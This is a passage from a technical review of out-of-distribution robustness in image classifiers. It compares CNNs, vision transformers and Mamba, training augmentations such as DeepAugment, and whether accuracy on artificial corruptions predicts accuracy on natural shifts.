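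Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) provide a rough substitute in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*. They trained ResNets and ViTs on ImageNet with only basic cropping and flipping. Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.0% on clean images and 44.6% on ImageNet-C, while ViT-S/16, which is the same size as DeiT-S, had 74.4% and 46.5%. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet had the higher accuracy, 22.2% compared with 20.0%.

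Without strong augmentation, the small transformer led by only 1.9 points on corrupted images and trailed on renditions. If the same lead held for Bai and colleagues' pair, the architecture would account for about a fifth, rather than 43%, of the 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C, and the rest would come from augmenting the transformer. The estimate is crude because Chen and colleagues averaged over 19 corruptions instead of 15 and used different training settings.

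Their other results make it plausible that augmentation helps transformers more. RandAugment and Mixup raised the clean accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 74.6% to 79.6%, but raised a ResNet-152's only from 78.5% to 78.8%. The optimizer can have a similarly uneven effect. Without strong augmentation, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favors flat minima, raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.6% to 56.5% and ResNet-152's only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Changing the optimizer for both networks therefore reversed their order. Bai and colleagues tried only SGD and AdamW.

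### How the best recipe was chosen

Bai and colleagues picked the ResNet's best recipe by its scores on the same shifted images that they used for the final comparison, but they did no such search for DeiT-S. This favours the ResNet somewhat, because the highest of several scores tends to be partly due to luck.

In practice, it matters more that someone without shifted test images would have chosen a different recipe. Among the ResNets that Bai and colleagues tested on shifted images, the one with the highest clean accuracy, 77.4%, has the cosine schedule and no strong augmentation. Choosing that recipe closes only 1.0 point of the 9.9-point gap on ImageNet-C and 0.1 points on each of the other two sets. However, Bai and colleagues tried only a handful of recipes, all 100 epochs long, and a wider search might have closed more of the gap.

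### One design per family

Bai and colleagues also compared two smaller networks, a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters and a DeiT-Mini with 10 million, and the transformer was again more robust. At each size, however, they used only one ResNet to represent CNNs and one DeiT to represent transformers. The ResNet design dated from 2015, while DeiT was new at the time of the study.

Pinto and colleagues compared more recent designs, each trained with its own recipe and pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and found that none was clearly the most robust. When they replaced an image's background with one from a different class rather than the same class, accuracy dropped by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to local windows. The networks classified cue-conflict images by shape 30.6%, 30.8% and 27.0% of the time, respectively. The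 comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training, but its results don't support the idea that transformers as a family are more robust than CNNs.

In *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, Rahman and Lee (2023) set out to compare 58 models under one training setup but used existing pretrained weights for most. Their ranking therefore cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training either.

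Whether a convolutional network is more robust than a transformer can depend on the choice of transformer. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, ConvNeXt is more robust than a baseline ViT of similar size. But it is less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, despite having higher clean accuracy.

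## Which parts of a transformer make a convolutional network more robust

Unlike a ResNet, a vision transformer uses attention, cuts the image into large patches at the start, combines information over long distances, and has fewer activation and normalization layers. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built the last three features into convolutional networks without attention to find out which of them matter for robustness. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier comparison of a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which attributed the transformer's robustness to its architecture.

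They trained all the networks of this size with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe and its heavy augmentation, so augmentation alone cannot explain the differences between them. The reported mCE is 51.2 for the ResNet-50 and 42.8 for DeiT-S. These are probably plain average error rates again, since DeiT-S has the same score in Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch comparison.

### Stronger starting networks

The ResNet-50 was 1.4 points less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, so Wang and colleagues first built four better ResNets. These use depthwise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel, and mix the channels with separate 1-by-1 convolutions. The four designs differ in layer width and the position of the depthwise convolution, and each needs about as much computation as DeiT-S.

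Their clean accuracy is 79.6% to 80.0%, against 79.8% for DeiT-S. They still score 47.7 to 50.1 on ImageNet-C and 10.6% to 12.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, where DeiT-S reaches 16.2%. All four match or beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-Sketch, and three of them do on ImageNet-R, so Wang and colleagues' description of them as much less robust than the transformer does not hold on every test. The gap left to explain is mainly on corrupted and stylized images.

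### Large patches

A ResNet begins with a 7-by-7 convolution and a max-pooling step, which together shrink the image by a factor of 4 in each direction. DeiT-S's 16-pixel patches shrink it by a factor of 16 in one step. Wang and colleagues gave the four ResNets a similar patch layer, removed some later shrinking steps to compensate, and added blocks to keep computation about the same. They also tried four 3-by-3 convolutions with stride 2, which shrink the image by the same factor more gradually. The table averages their results over the four designs.

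| First layers | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE as reported) | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet's own | 79.8% | 48.7 | 11.6% | 29.7% |
| 4-pixel patches | 79.9% | 49.4 | 12.1% | 29.6% |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.8% | 46.4 | 14.6% | 31.0% |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.1% | 43.6 | 16.9% | 31.8% |
| Four small convolutions | 79.5% | 48.0 | 16.5% | 30.2% |

The effect of cutting the image into patches depends on patch size. Patches of 4 pixels make almost no difference. Patches of 16 pixels lower the ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, by about 5 points, which is most of the way to DeiT-S's 42.8. They also reduce clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the design.

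Wang and colleagues conclude that the small convolutions contribute little to robustness. This fits the ImageNet-C scores, but on Stylized-ImageNet the small convolutions gain nearly as much as the 16-pixel patches. Shrinking the image early may be enough to help with unfamiliar textures, but robustness to corruption seems to need the single large filter.

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, offer an explanation for the effect on noise. They measure how much of the noise in an image gets through the first filter:

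$$\gamma(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert K_k * \eta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 HW} \le \frac{C}{k^2}$$

Here K_k is a filter of k by k pixels, η is independent noise of variance σ² on every pixel of an H-by-W image, and C is a constant. In the simplest case, the filter averages its k² pixels. The noise on different pixels partly cancels, so the average has 1/k² of the noise variance of a single pixel, or 1/256 for a 16-by-16 patch. The proof assumes that the filter suppresses fine detail, so it does not cover filters that respond to thin lines.

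A filter that averages away noise also averages away part of the image, and Kim and colleagues' survey of 1,174 pretrained models shows the resulting loss of accuracy. When they added noise, a transformer with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places in the accuracy ranking, and its 16-pixel counterpart rose 375. But the 32-pixel model was still less accurate on the noisy images (58.4% against 62.2%) and had lost almost as many points (16.5 against 16.9). It rose further mostly because it started lower. Doubling the patch size also cuts the number of patches a transformer processes to a quarter, whereas Wang and colleagues kept computation constant. When Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five small datasets, however, larger first filters did raise accuracy under noise.

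### Larger kernels

Wang and colleagues imitated attention's long range by enlarging the depthwise kernels in steps from 3 to 13 pixels. Because the kernels are depthwise, the full increase added only about 0.3 billion operations to a total of roughly 4.6 billion in most designs. Larger kernels generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with diminishing returns.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, varied only the kernel size in ConvNeXt-T, a small version of ConvNeXt, and trained each variant for 120 epochs.

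| Kernel | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 79.4% | 5.2% | 28.9% |
| 7 × 7 | 80.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 81.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| 31 × 31 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| 51 × 51 | 81.6% | 10.7% | 31.8% |

Some of the gain on shifted images probably comes with the 2.2-point gain in clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues also shrank the kernels of RepLKNet, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet-21k, from 31 pixels to 3. Accuracy fell from 29.4% to 14.6% on ImageNet-A and from 43.9% to 32.9% on ImageNet-R. The comparison leaves out clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects lost robustness and how much reflects a generally worse network. Very large kernels are not essential, since ConvNeXt-B, with 7-pixel kernels, beat the similarly sized 31-pixel RepLKNet on clean images and on all three shifted test sets in the study.

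### Fewer activation and normalization layers

A ResNet block has three convolutions, each followed by a normalization layer and a ReLU activation function. A transformer block has fewer normalization layers and activation functions. Wang and colleagues kept only one of each per block. They don't explain why this should improve robustness. One possibility is that ReLU discards information by setting every negative value to zero, so a network with fewer ReLUs preserves more of the input.

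The position of the remaining activation strongly affects accuracy. In the design that puts the depthwise convolution first, clean accuracy was 80.1% with the activation after the second convolution, but only 67.8% after the first and 68.7% after the third. In all four designs, the best position was after the convolution that increases the number of channels. With only one normalization layer as well, the same design improved from 47.9 to 45.0 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) and from 42.9% to 47.2% on ImageNet-R, and its clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Removing normalization layers made training up to 23% faster.

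### All three changes together

Wang and colleagues then combined 16-pixel patches, 11-pixel kernels and the reduced layers. One design used 7-pixel kernels instead because larger ones made its training unstable. They also trained versions that left out one change at a time, which makes it possible to estimate what each adds to the other two. The estimates are again averages over the four designs.

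| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE as reported) | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 79.8% | 48.7 | 11.6% | 42.2% | 29.7% |
| All three | 79.4% | 41.7 | 19.4% | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Without large patches | 81.0% | 44.6 | 14.1% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Without larger kernels | 79.2% | 41.7 | 17.6% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| Without layer removal | 78.6% | 42.8 | 18.7% | 45.4% | 31.7% |
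| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 16.2% | 41.9% | 29.1% |

Of the three changes, large patches help the most on corrupted and stylized images. Once the other two changes are in place, larger kernels add 1.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet and almost nothing elsewhere. The reduced layers matter most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and they recover part of the clean accuracy lost by using large patches.

With all three changes, the simplest of the four designs scores 42.3 on ImageNet-C, slightly better than DeiT-S. It also beats DeiT-S by 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet, 4.0 on ImageNet-R and 3.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet-C lead is small for a single run, but over three further runs it averaged 41.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The best design reached 40.9.

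None of these networks uses self-attention, so attention is not necessary to reach a transformer's level of robustness on these four tests. It could still contribute in a transformer, where it serves the same function as larger kernels in a CNN. Ponnock tested one aspect of this by varying how similar the attention patterns of different patches were, and found that effective robustness did not change correspondingly.

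The experiment nevertheless supports Bai and colleagues' broader claim that architecture affects robustness. With the same data, augmentation and number of epochs, structural changes alone lowered the average ImageNet-C score (lower is better) by 7 points. The distillation results also support the claim. With DeiT-S as the teacher, the four unmodified ResNets remained far less robust than DeiT-S on corrupted images, while the modified ones scored about the same as they had without a teacher.

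ImageNet-A is an exception. The modified networks score 11.8% to 14.0% on it, above the ResNet-50's 7.0% but well below DeiT-S's 19.9%. With test images of 320 pixels instead of 224, they reach 19.0% to 22.3%, against 23.6% for DeiT-S. Wang and colleagues suggest that the objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small. The modified networks may recognize small objects less well because they end with a 7-by-7 grid of features, while DeiT-S keeps its 14-by-14 grid of patches to the end.

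### Whether the recipe favours transformer-like designs

The DeiT training recipe was tuned for a transformer, so a CNN that resembles a transformer might improve under it simply because the recipe suits it better. *ResNet strikes back* shows how much this can matter. It tunes one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, then trains both networks with both recipes.

| | ResNet's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
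|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, clean accuracy | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S, clean accuracy | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNetV2 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S, ImageNetV2 | 68.1% | 69.2% |

Each network has the higher clean accuracy under its own recipe. On ImageNetV2, DeiT-S leads by 1.3 points with its own recipe and by 0.2 points with the ResNet's. The 0.2-point lead is too small to interpret, since accuracy on ImageNetV2 had a standard deviation of 0.23 points across 100 training runs of the ResNet-50.

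The objection applies more to some of the changes than to others. Larger kernels and fewer layers raised both clean accuracy and robustness in most designs, as expected if they made the networks better suited to the recipe. The 16-pixel patches greatly improved the ImageNet-C score but lowered clean accuracy, so their effect is harder to explain by a better fit to the recipe.

A fair test would tune a separate recipe for each architecture, with the same search budget, and compare the results:

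$$f\big(A_1,\,T^*(A_1)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad f\big(A_2,\,T^*(A_2)\big)$$

Here f is OOD accuracy, A₁ and A₂ are the architectures, and T*(A) is the best recipe found for architecture A. The search for recipes would have to use images outside the final test set, and several runs per network would show how much of the difference is due to chance. Training each network with the other's recipe, and with both weak and strong augmentation, would show whether large patches still help when augmentation is weaker. Wang and colleagues used only strong augmentation, so this can't be determined from their results.

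The selection criterion matters for architecture too. In all four designs, clean accuracy was highest with patches of 4 or 8 pixels. Someone choosing by clean accuracy alone would have rejected the 16-pixel patches and lost much of the robustness to corruption.

### ConvNeXt against current transformers

ConvNeXt, introduced in 2022, already combined several of these features. It has 4-pixel patches, 7-pixel kernels, few activation and normalization layers, and no attention. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-T scored 41.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, while Swin-T, a transformer that has equally small patches and needs the same amount of computation, scored 48.4. ConvNeXt-T also did better on the other three shifted sets, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. Large patches are therefore not the only way to make a CNN robust to corruption.

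Pinto and colleagues compared published models with their own recipes and also measured accuracy on four shifted test sets. The models below have 86 to 88 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 75.4% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 59.6% | 49.7% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
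| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 43.2% | 24.2% | 66.3% | 18.2% |

ConvNeXt-B is the most accurate on every test, and the gap between the two transformers is far larger than the gap between the better one and ConvNeXt-B. Among the larger models, Swin-L beats ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-A by 1.3 points and trails it slightly on the rest. Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner because they also tested other forms of reliability, including calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. ViT-B/16 was the best calibrated on clean images, Swin-L on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and ConvNeXt-B on ImageNetV2.

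Another of their experiments tested whether attention prevents a network from relying on shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class, and fine-tuned each network on these pairs. Accuracy stayed above 95% for every network when they randomised the photographs, but fell to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing, when they randomised the digits. Both families had learned to use the digit, which was easier, and ignored the photograph.

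Pretraining had a larger effect than the choice between ConvNeXt and Swin. Without ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B scored 10.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 16.8 points lower on ImageNet-A, but only 1.8 points lower on clean images. On all five tests, it still did better than a Swin-B trained the same way.

### How preprocessing changes the scores

For their main results, Pinto and colleagues used one standard procedure, resizing each test image to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224. They repeated the tests with the settings that a widely used software library recommends for each model. Their supplement reports that the scores of ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT hardly changed, but those of BiT, a family of large ResNets, changed considerably.

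| Network | Settings | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50×1 | Standard | 74.0% | 11.0% | 39.9% | 27.3% |
| BiT-R50×1 | Recommended | 80.1% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 24.7% |
| BiT-R152×4 | Standard | 78.2% | 30.8% | 47.6% | 35.1% |
| BiT-R152×4 | Recommended | 84.5% | 58.5% | 54.1% | 41.2% |

With no further training, the largest BiT model goes from far behind Swin-L on ImageNet-A to within half a point of it. The smallest overtakes ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A but gets slightly worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The likely reason is image size, since the BiT models were designed for larger inputs. Larger images also helped Wang and colleagues' networks on ImageNet-A, but they can reduce accuracy under noise. In Kim and colleagues' survey, one ViT-B/16's accuracy under noise was 60.9% at 224 pixels and 54.9% at 384, although its accuracy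 on clean images was higher at the larger size.

Scores from different studies can be hard to compare even for the same model. Chen and colleagues report 33.9% on ImageNet-A and 45.5% on ImageNet-R for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while Pinto and colleagues report 52.6% and 62.5%, although the clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. The gap may arise because each test set covers only 200 classes and only one of the evaluations ignored answers outside them, which raises a model's score.

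### Attention, linear attention and Mamba

The newer architecture VMamba uses no attention, so it provides another test of whether attention matters. In *CNS-Bench*, it was more robust than transformers and CNNs of similar size and clean accuracy, although the transformer DeiT3 came close. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) also found VMamba better than leading transformers on ImageNet-R, but reported relatively weak gains from larger versions on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

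In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) matched the training more closely. They compared a ViT with ordinary attention, a ViT with linear attention and a Mamba network, each with 85 to 88 million parameters. Linear attention saves computation by replacing the softmax, the step that turns similarities between patches into weights. They trained all three networks on ImageNet without labels using DINO, which teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting features to predict the labels.

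| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 78.2% | 66.6% | 25.5% | 15.4% | 38.0% |
| Mamba | 78.1% | 66.6% | 27.6% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| Linear attention | 74.7% | 62.5% | 21.6% | 9.6% | 32.7% |

Yang and colleagues rank self-attention first, but Mamba leads by 2.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ties on ImageNetV2. Self-attention's clearest advantage is 4.9 points on ImageNet-R. The two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so their structure seems to affect which shifts they handle well more than their overall robustness. Linear attention does worst on every test, but its lower clean accuracy may explain much of that.

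Yang and colleagues explain their ranking by how varied the connections between distant patches can be. Each layer multiplies the patches' features by a matrix of weights, and the rank of that matrix limits how many independent patterns it can contain. In blocks of 256 by 256 weights between distant patches, self-attention can reach the full rank of 256, while linear attention is limited to 64. They argue that Mamba can exceed 64 because it multiplies its weights by a learned mask, whose entries are products of numbers a, one for each step between patch j and a later patch i:

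$$L_{ij} = a_i\,a_{i-1}\cdots a_{j+1} = \big(a_i\cdots a_{m+1}\big)\big(a_m\cdots a_{j+1}\big)$$

The second form splits the product at a patch m between the two groups of patches. One factor then depends only on i and the other only on j, so the mask has rank at most 1 in such a block and cannot raise Mamba's limit above 64. Rank therefore does not explain why Mamba did better than linear attention in these tests.

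## Whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural shifts

Many of the gains described so far were measured on test images that a program had degraded or repainted. Classifiers in use also face natural shifts, where the images are unaltered but come from a different source than the training set. Two studies from 2020 disagree about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to these shifts.

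### The line through the standard models

Taori and colleagues tested their 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models include the 78 standard ones that define the line, 86 with a deliberate robustness measure, such as anti-aliasing, special augmentation or training on adversarial images, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet provides. The natural test sets include ImageNetV2, frames from two video collections (ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust), and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

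Among standard models, a linear fit on clean accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 83% on YTBB-Robust. On ImageNetV2, the standard architectures lie within about one point of the fitted line. A better architecture therefore gains about as much on new photographs as its clean accuracy predicts.

A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise, altered contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression averaged 51.8% accuracy under corruption, compared with 42.1% for a baseline, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.1 points. Because its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower than the baseline's, it also classified fewer ImageNetV2 images correctly.

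Across all non-standard models, effective robustness under corruption had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Some single corruptions were better predictors, and for brightness changes the correlation reached 0.56. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, about the same as the baseline's −0.4. A corruption can therefore help predict which models will do well even if training on it doesn't help.

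Taori and colleagues concluded that existing methods for improving robustness helped little or not at all on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which added at most about 2 points on ImageNetV2.

### Test sets that separate the causes

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues replied that existing test sets change several things at once, such as time, place and camera, without specifying how. When a method fails on such a set, it is unclear which change caused the failure. They therefore collected four new sets, including ImageNet-R.

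| Test set | Images | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions | Style and medium |
| Real Blurry Images | 1,000 photographs found by searching for a class name and "blurry" | Sharpness |
| StreetView StoreFronts | Shop fronts from Google StreetView, in 20 business types | Country, year or camera, one at a time |
| DeepFashion Remixed | Photographs of clothing | Size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom, one at a time |

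The last two sets have their own training images. The storefront training set has 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. The test images were taken in France, in 2017 or 2018, or with an older camera.

Hendrycks and colleagues used these sets, along with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, to test four hypotheses about what makes a classifier more robust. In most experiments they made one change to a ResNet-50. They replaced it with a larger network, added a small self-attention module, trained it with diverse augmentation, or pretrained it on ImageNet-21k.

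| Hypothesis | ImageNet-C | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing | Storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Self-attention helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Diverse augmentation helps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pretraining helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not tested |

"No" here means either that there is no evidence or that there is evidence against. Only augmentation has a result on the storefront dataset, because the researchers could keep each version of it for just 30 days.

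### How DeepAugment alters an image

The study also introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a damaged neural network. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a trained image-to-image network, which turns one picture into another. Hendrycks and colleagues used CAE, which compresses and reconstructs an image, and EDSR, which raises an image's resolution.
2. Distort the network's weights with a random selection of operations, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their signs or flipping them.
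3. Pass a training image through the network, applying more random distortions to the signals between its layers.
4. Save the output under the original image's label.

In the published pseudocode, the procedure has a 5% chance at each image of restoring the clean weights and drawing new distortions. An intact network would reproduce the image faithfully. The damaged one usually keeps the object recognisable but distorts its appearance in ways that depend on the image, which a fixed operation such as rotation cannot do. The two networks produce two distorted copies of ImageNet, and the classifier trains on both copies and the originals.

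DeepAugment's image-to-image network does not need training. A variant called Noise2Net sends each image through four blocks that compute x + εf(x), where f is a small network with random weights and ε is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. It lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for ordinary DeepAugment. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the variety of the distortions than from what CAE and EDSR learned about images.

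The table compares DeepAugment with the other changes to a ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R error | Error on blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| With self-attention (CBAM) | 22.4% | 70.0 | 63.2% | 56.5% |
| With ImageNet-21k pretraining | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% | 54.4% |
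| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 69.3 | 58.7% | 54.3% |

DeepAugment alone lowers mCE by 16.3 points and the error on ImageNet-R by 6.1. Adding AugMix brings the reductions to 23.1 and 10.7 points. The two methods' gains on ImageNet-R are nearly additive, so the network seems to learn different things from each. DeepAugment also triples the number of training images, so if the number of epochs stayed the same, some of its gain could come from longer training.

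### One model measured against the line

These errors alone do not show whether a network does better than its clean accuracy predicts, which is the question Taori and colleagues ask. Two standard networks from Hendrycks and colleagues' results are enough to draw a rough version of the prediction line for ImageNet-R. The ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 36.1% on the renditions. A large ResNeXt-101 scores 93.8% and 42.5%, respectively.

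The logit transform turns the clean accuracies into 2.456 and 2.717, and the accuracies on renditions into −0.571 and −0.302. The line through these two points has a slope of 1.03. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a clean accuracy of 92.0%, or 2.442 after the transform, so the line predicts

$$\text{logit}(\beta) = -0.571 + 1.03\,(2.442 - 2.456) = -0.585, \qquad \beta = 35.8\%$$

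The network's actual accuracy on renditions is 46.8%, 11.0 points above the prediction. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own testbed and report a gap of 10.2 points, using a fit to all their standard models. The same rough line gives estimates for the other changes.

| Network | Clean accuracy, 200 classes | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Predicted by the line | Difference |
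|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 40.0% | +1.3 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 93.0% | 36.8% | 39.3% | −2.5 |
| ResNet-50 with pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% | 39.3% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 38.9% | +2.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 37.4% | +4.8 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 33.1% | +8.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 35.8% | +11.0 |

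Differences of about 2 points mean little here, since another standard ResNeXt-101 is also 2 points above the line. Style transfer and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix are clearly above it. The ResNet-152 is almost as accurate on renditions as the network trained with DeepAugment, but its higher clean accuracy predicts most of its gain. Hendrycks and colleagues count that gain as support for larger models, while Taori and colleagues would not call it robustness, so they disagree partly about what counts as robustness.

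The results also depend on the test set. The same ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix averages 58.3% accuracy under corruption, nearly 17 points more than a standard ResNet-50, and its accuracy on renditions is 10 points higher than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On ImageNetV2, which consists of new, ordinary photographs, its effective robustness is −0.1, so it does no better than predicted. Taori and colleagues also found no effective robustness from DeepAugment on ObjectNet.

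### Which natural shifts augmentation helps with

Blurry photographs are the closest natural counterpart to ImageNet-C. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but lowered the error on real blurry photographs by only 7 points. With only 1,000 photographs, a 2-point difference between methods could be chance, but a 7-point difference is too large. Training on adversarial images made the network worse on both artificial and real blur.

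Renditions differ from photographs largely in texture and colour, which style transfer and DeepAugment also change. Taori and colleagues' own data support a connection between corruptions and renditions. Among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.76. It was 0.35 when the other non-standard models were included. However, *CNS-Bench* notes that the images in ImageNet-R also differ strongly in shape and perspective, so a gain there may not be due entirely to robustness to changes in style.

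The storefronts give a very different result. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Same conditions | France | Older camera | 2018 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 30.2% |

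Testing on storefronts in France instead of the United States doubles the error, and no augmentation reduces it by more than 1.3 points. DeepAugment, the best single method on renditions, raises the French error by 2.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops have visibly different buildings and storefront designs. Distorting the texture of American shops does not reproduce these differences. Changing the year or the camera raises the error by at most 1.4 points even without augmentation. Augmentation therefore has almost no added error to remove in these tests, so they are weak evidence about whether it would help with a larger change in time or equipment.

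The score on the clothing photographs is mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the correct labels above the wrong ones. A standard ResNet-50 scores 77.6 under the training conditions and averages 55.1 over the eight shifts. AugMix raises these scores by 2.8 and 2.2 points, and pretraining raises both by 3.2, so neither method noticeably narrows the gap between the two scores.

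Similarity between the augmentation and the shift explains only part of the gains. Random erasing blanks out rectangles, much as another object might hide part of a garment, and raised the score under heavy occlusion from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer raised it to 43.2, though it hides nothing. On YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG compression was 5.4 points above the line and 6.3 points more accurate than its baseline. This may be because online video is usually compressed, but training on greyscale images put a network 6.9 points above the same line for no obvious reason. The line fits YTBB-Robust less closely than ImageNetV2, so these figures are less certain.

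Together with the results for blur and renditions, the evidence favours Hendrycks and colleagues on shifts in texture or sharpness, and Taori and colleagues on shifts in which objects and scenes appear. *CNS-Bench* later also found some transfer from artificial to real images. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal parts of ImageNet photographs and generated images with controlled shifts improved its accuracy on a shifted real-world dataset, with no significant loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

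### How widely the line holds

Taori and colleagues' standard models were all CNNs trained on ImageNet. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models, including vision transformers and much older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours (which labels an image by its most similar training examples). It used the probit transform, which stretches the ends of the accuracy scale much as the logit does.

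| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Changing a model's size, regularization or optimizer moved it along the line relating clean accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy, not off it. Stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training images had the same effect. Older methods without convolution or attention fell on the same line as the neural networks. This is strong evidence that architecture affects accuracy on newly collected photographs mainly through clean accuracy.

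The linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy does not hold on every shift. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. On Camelyon17, models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong augmentation narrowed it considerably but did not remove it, whereas pretraining on ImageNet did not make clean accuracy a better predictor. The slides differ mostly in staining and imaging, so this is another natural shift in appearance on which augmentation matters.

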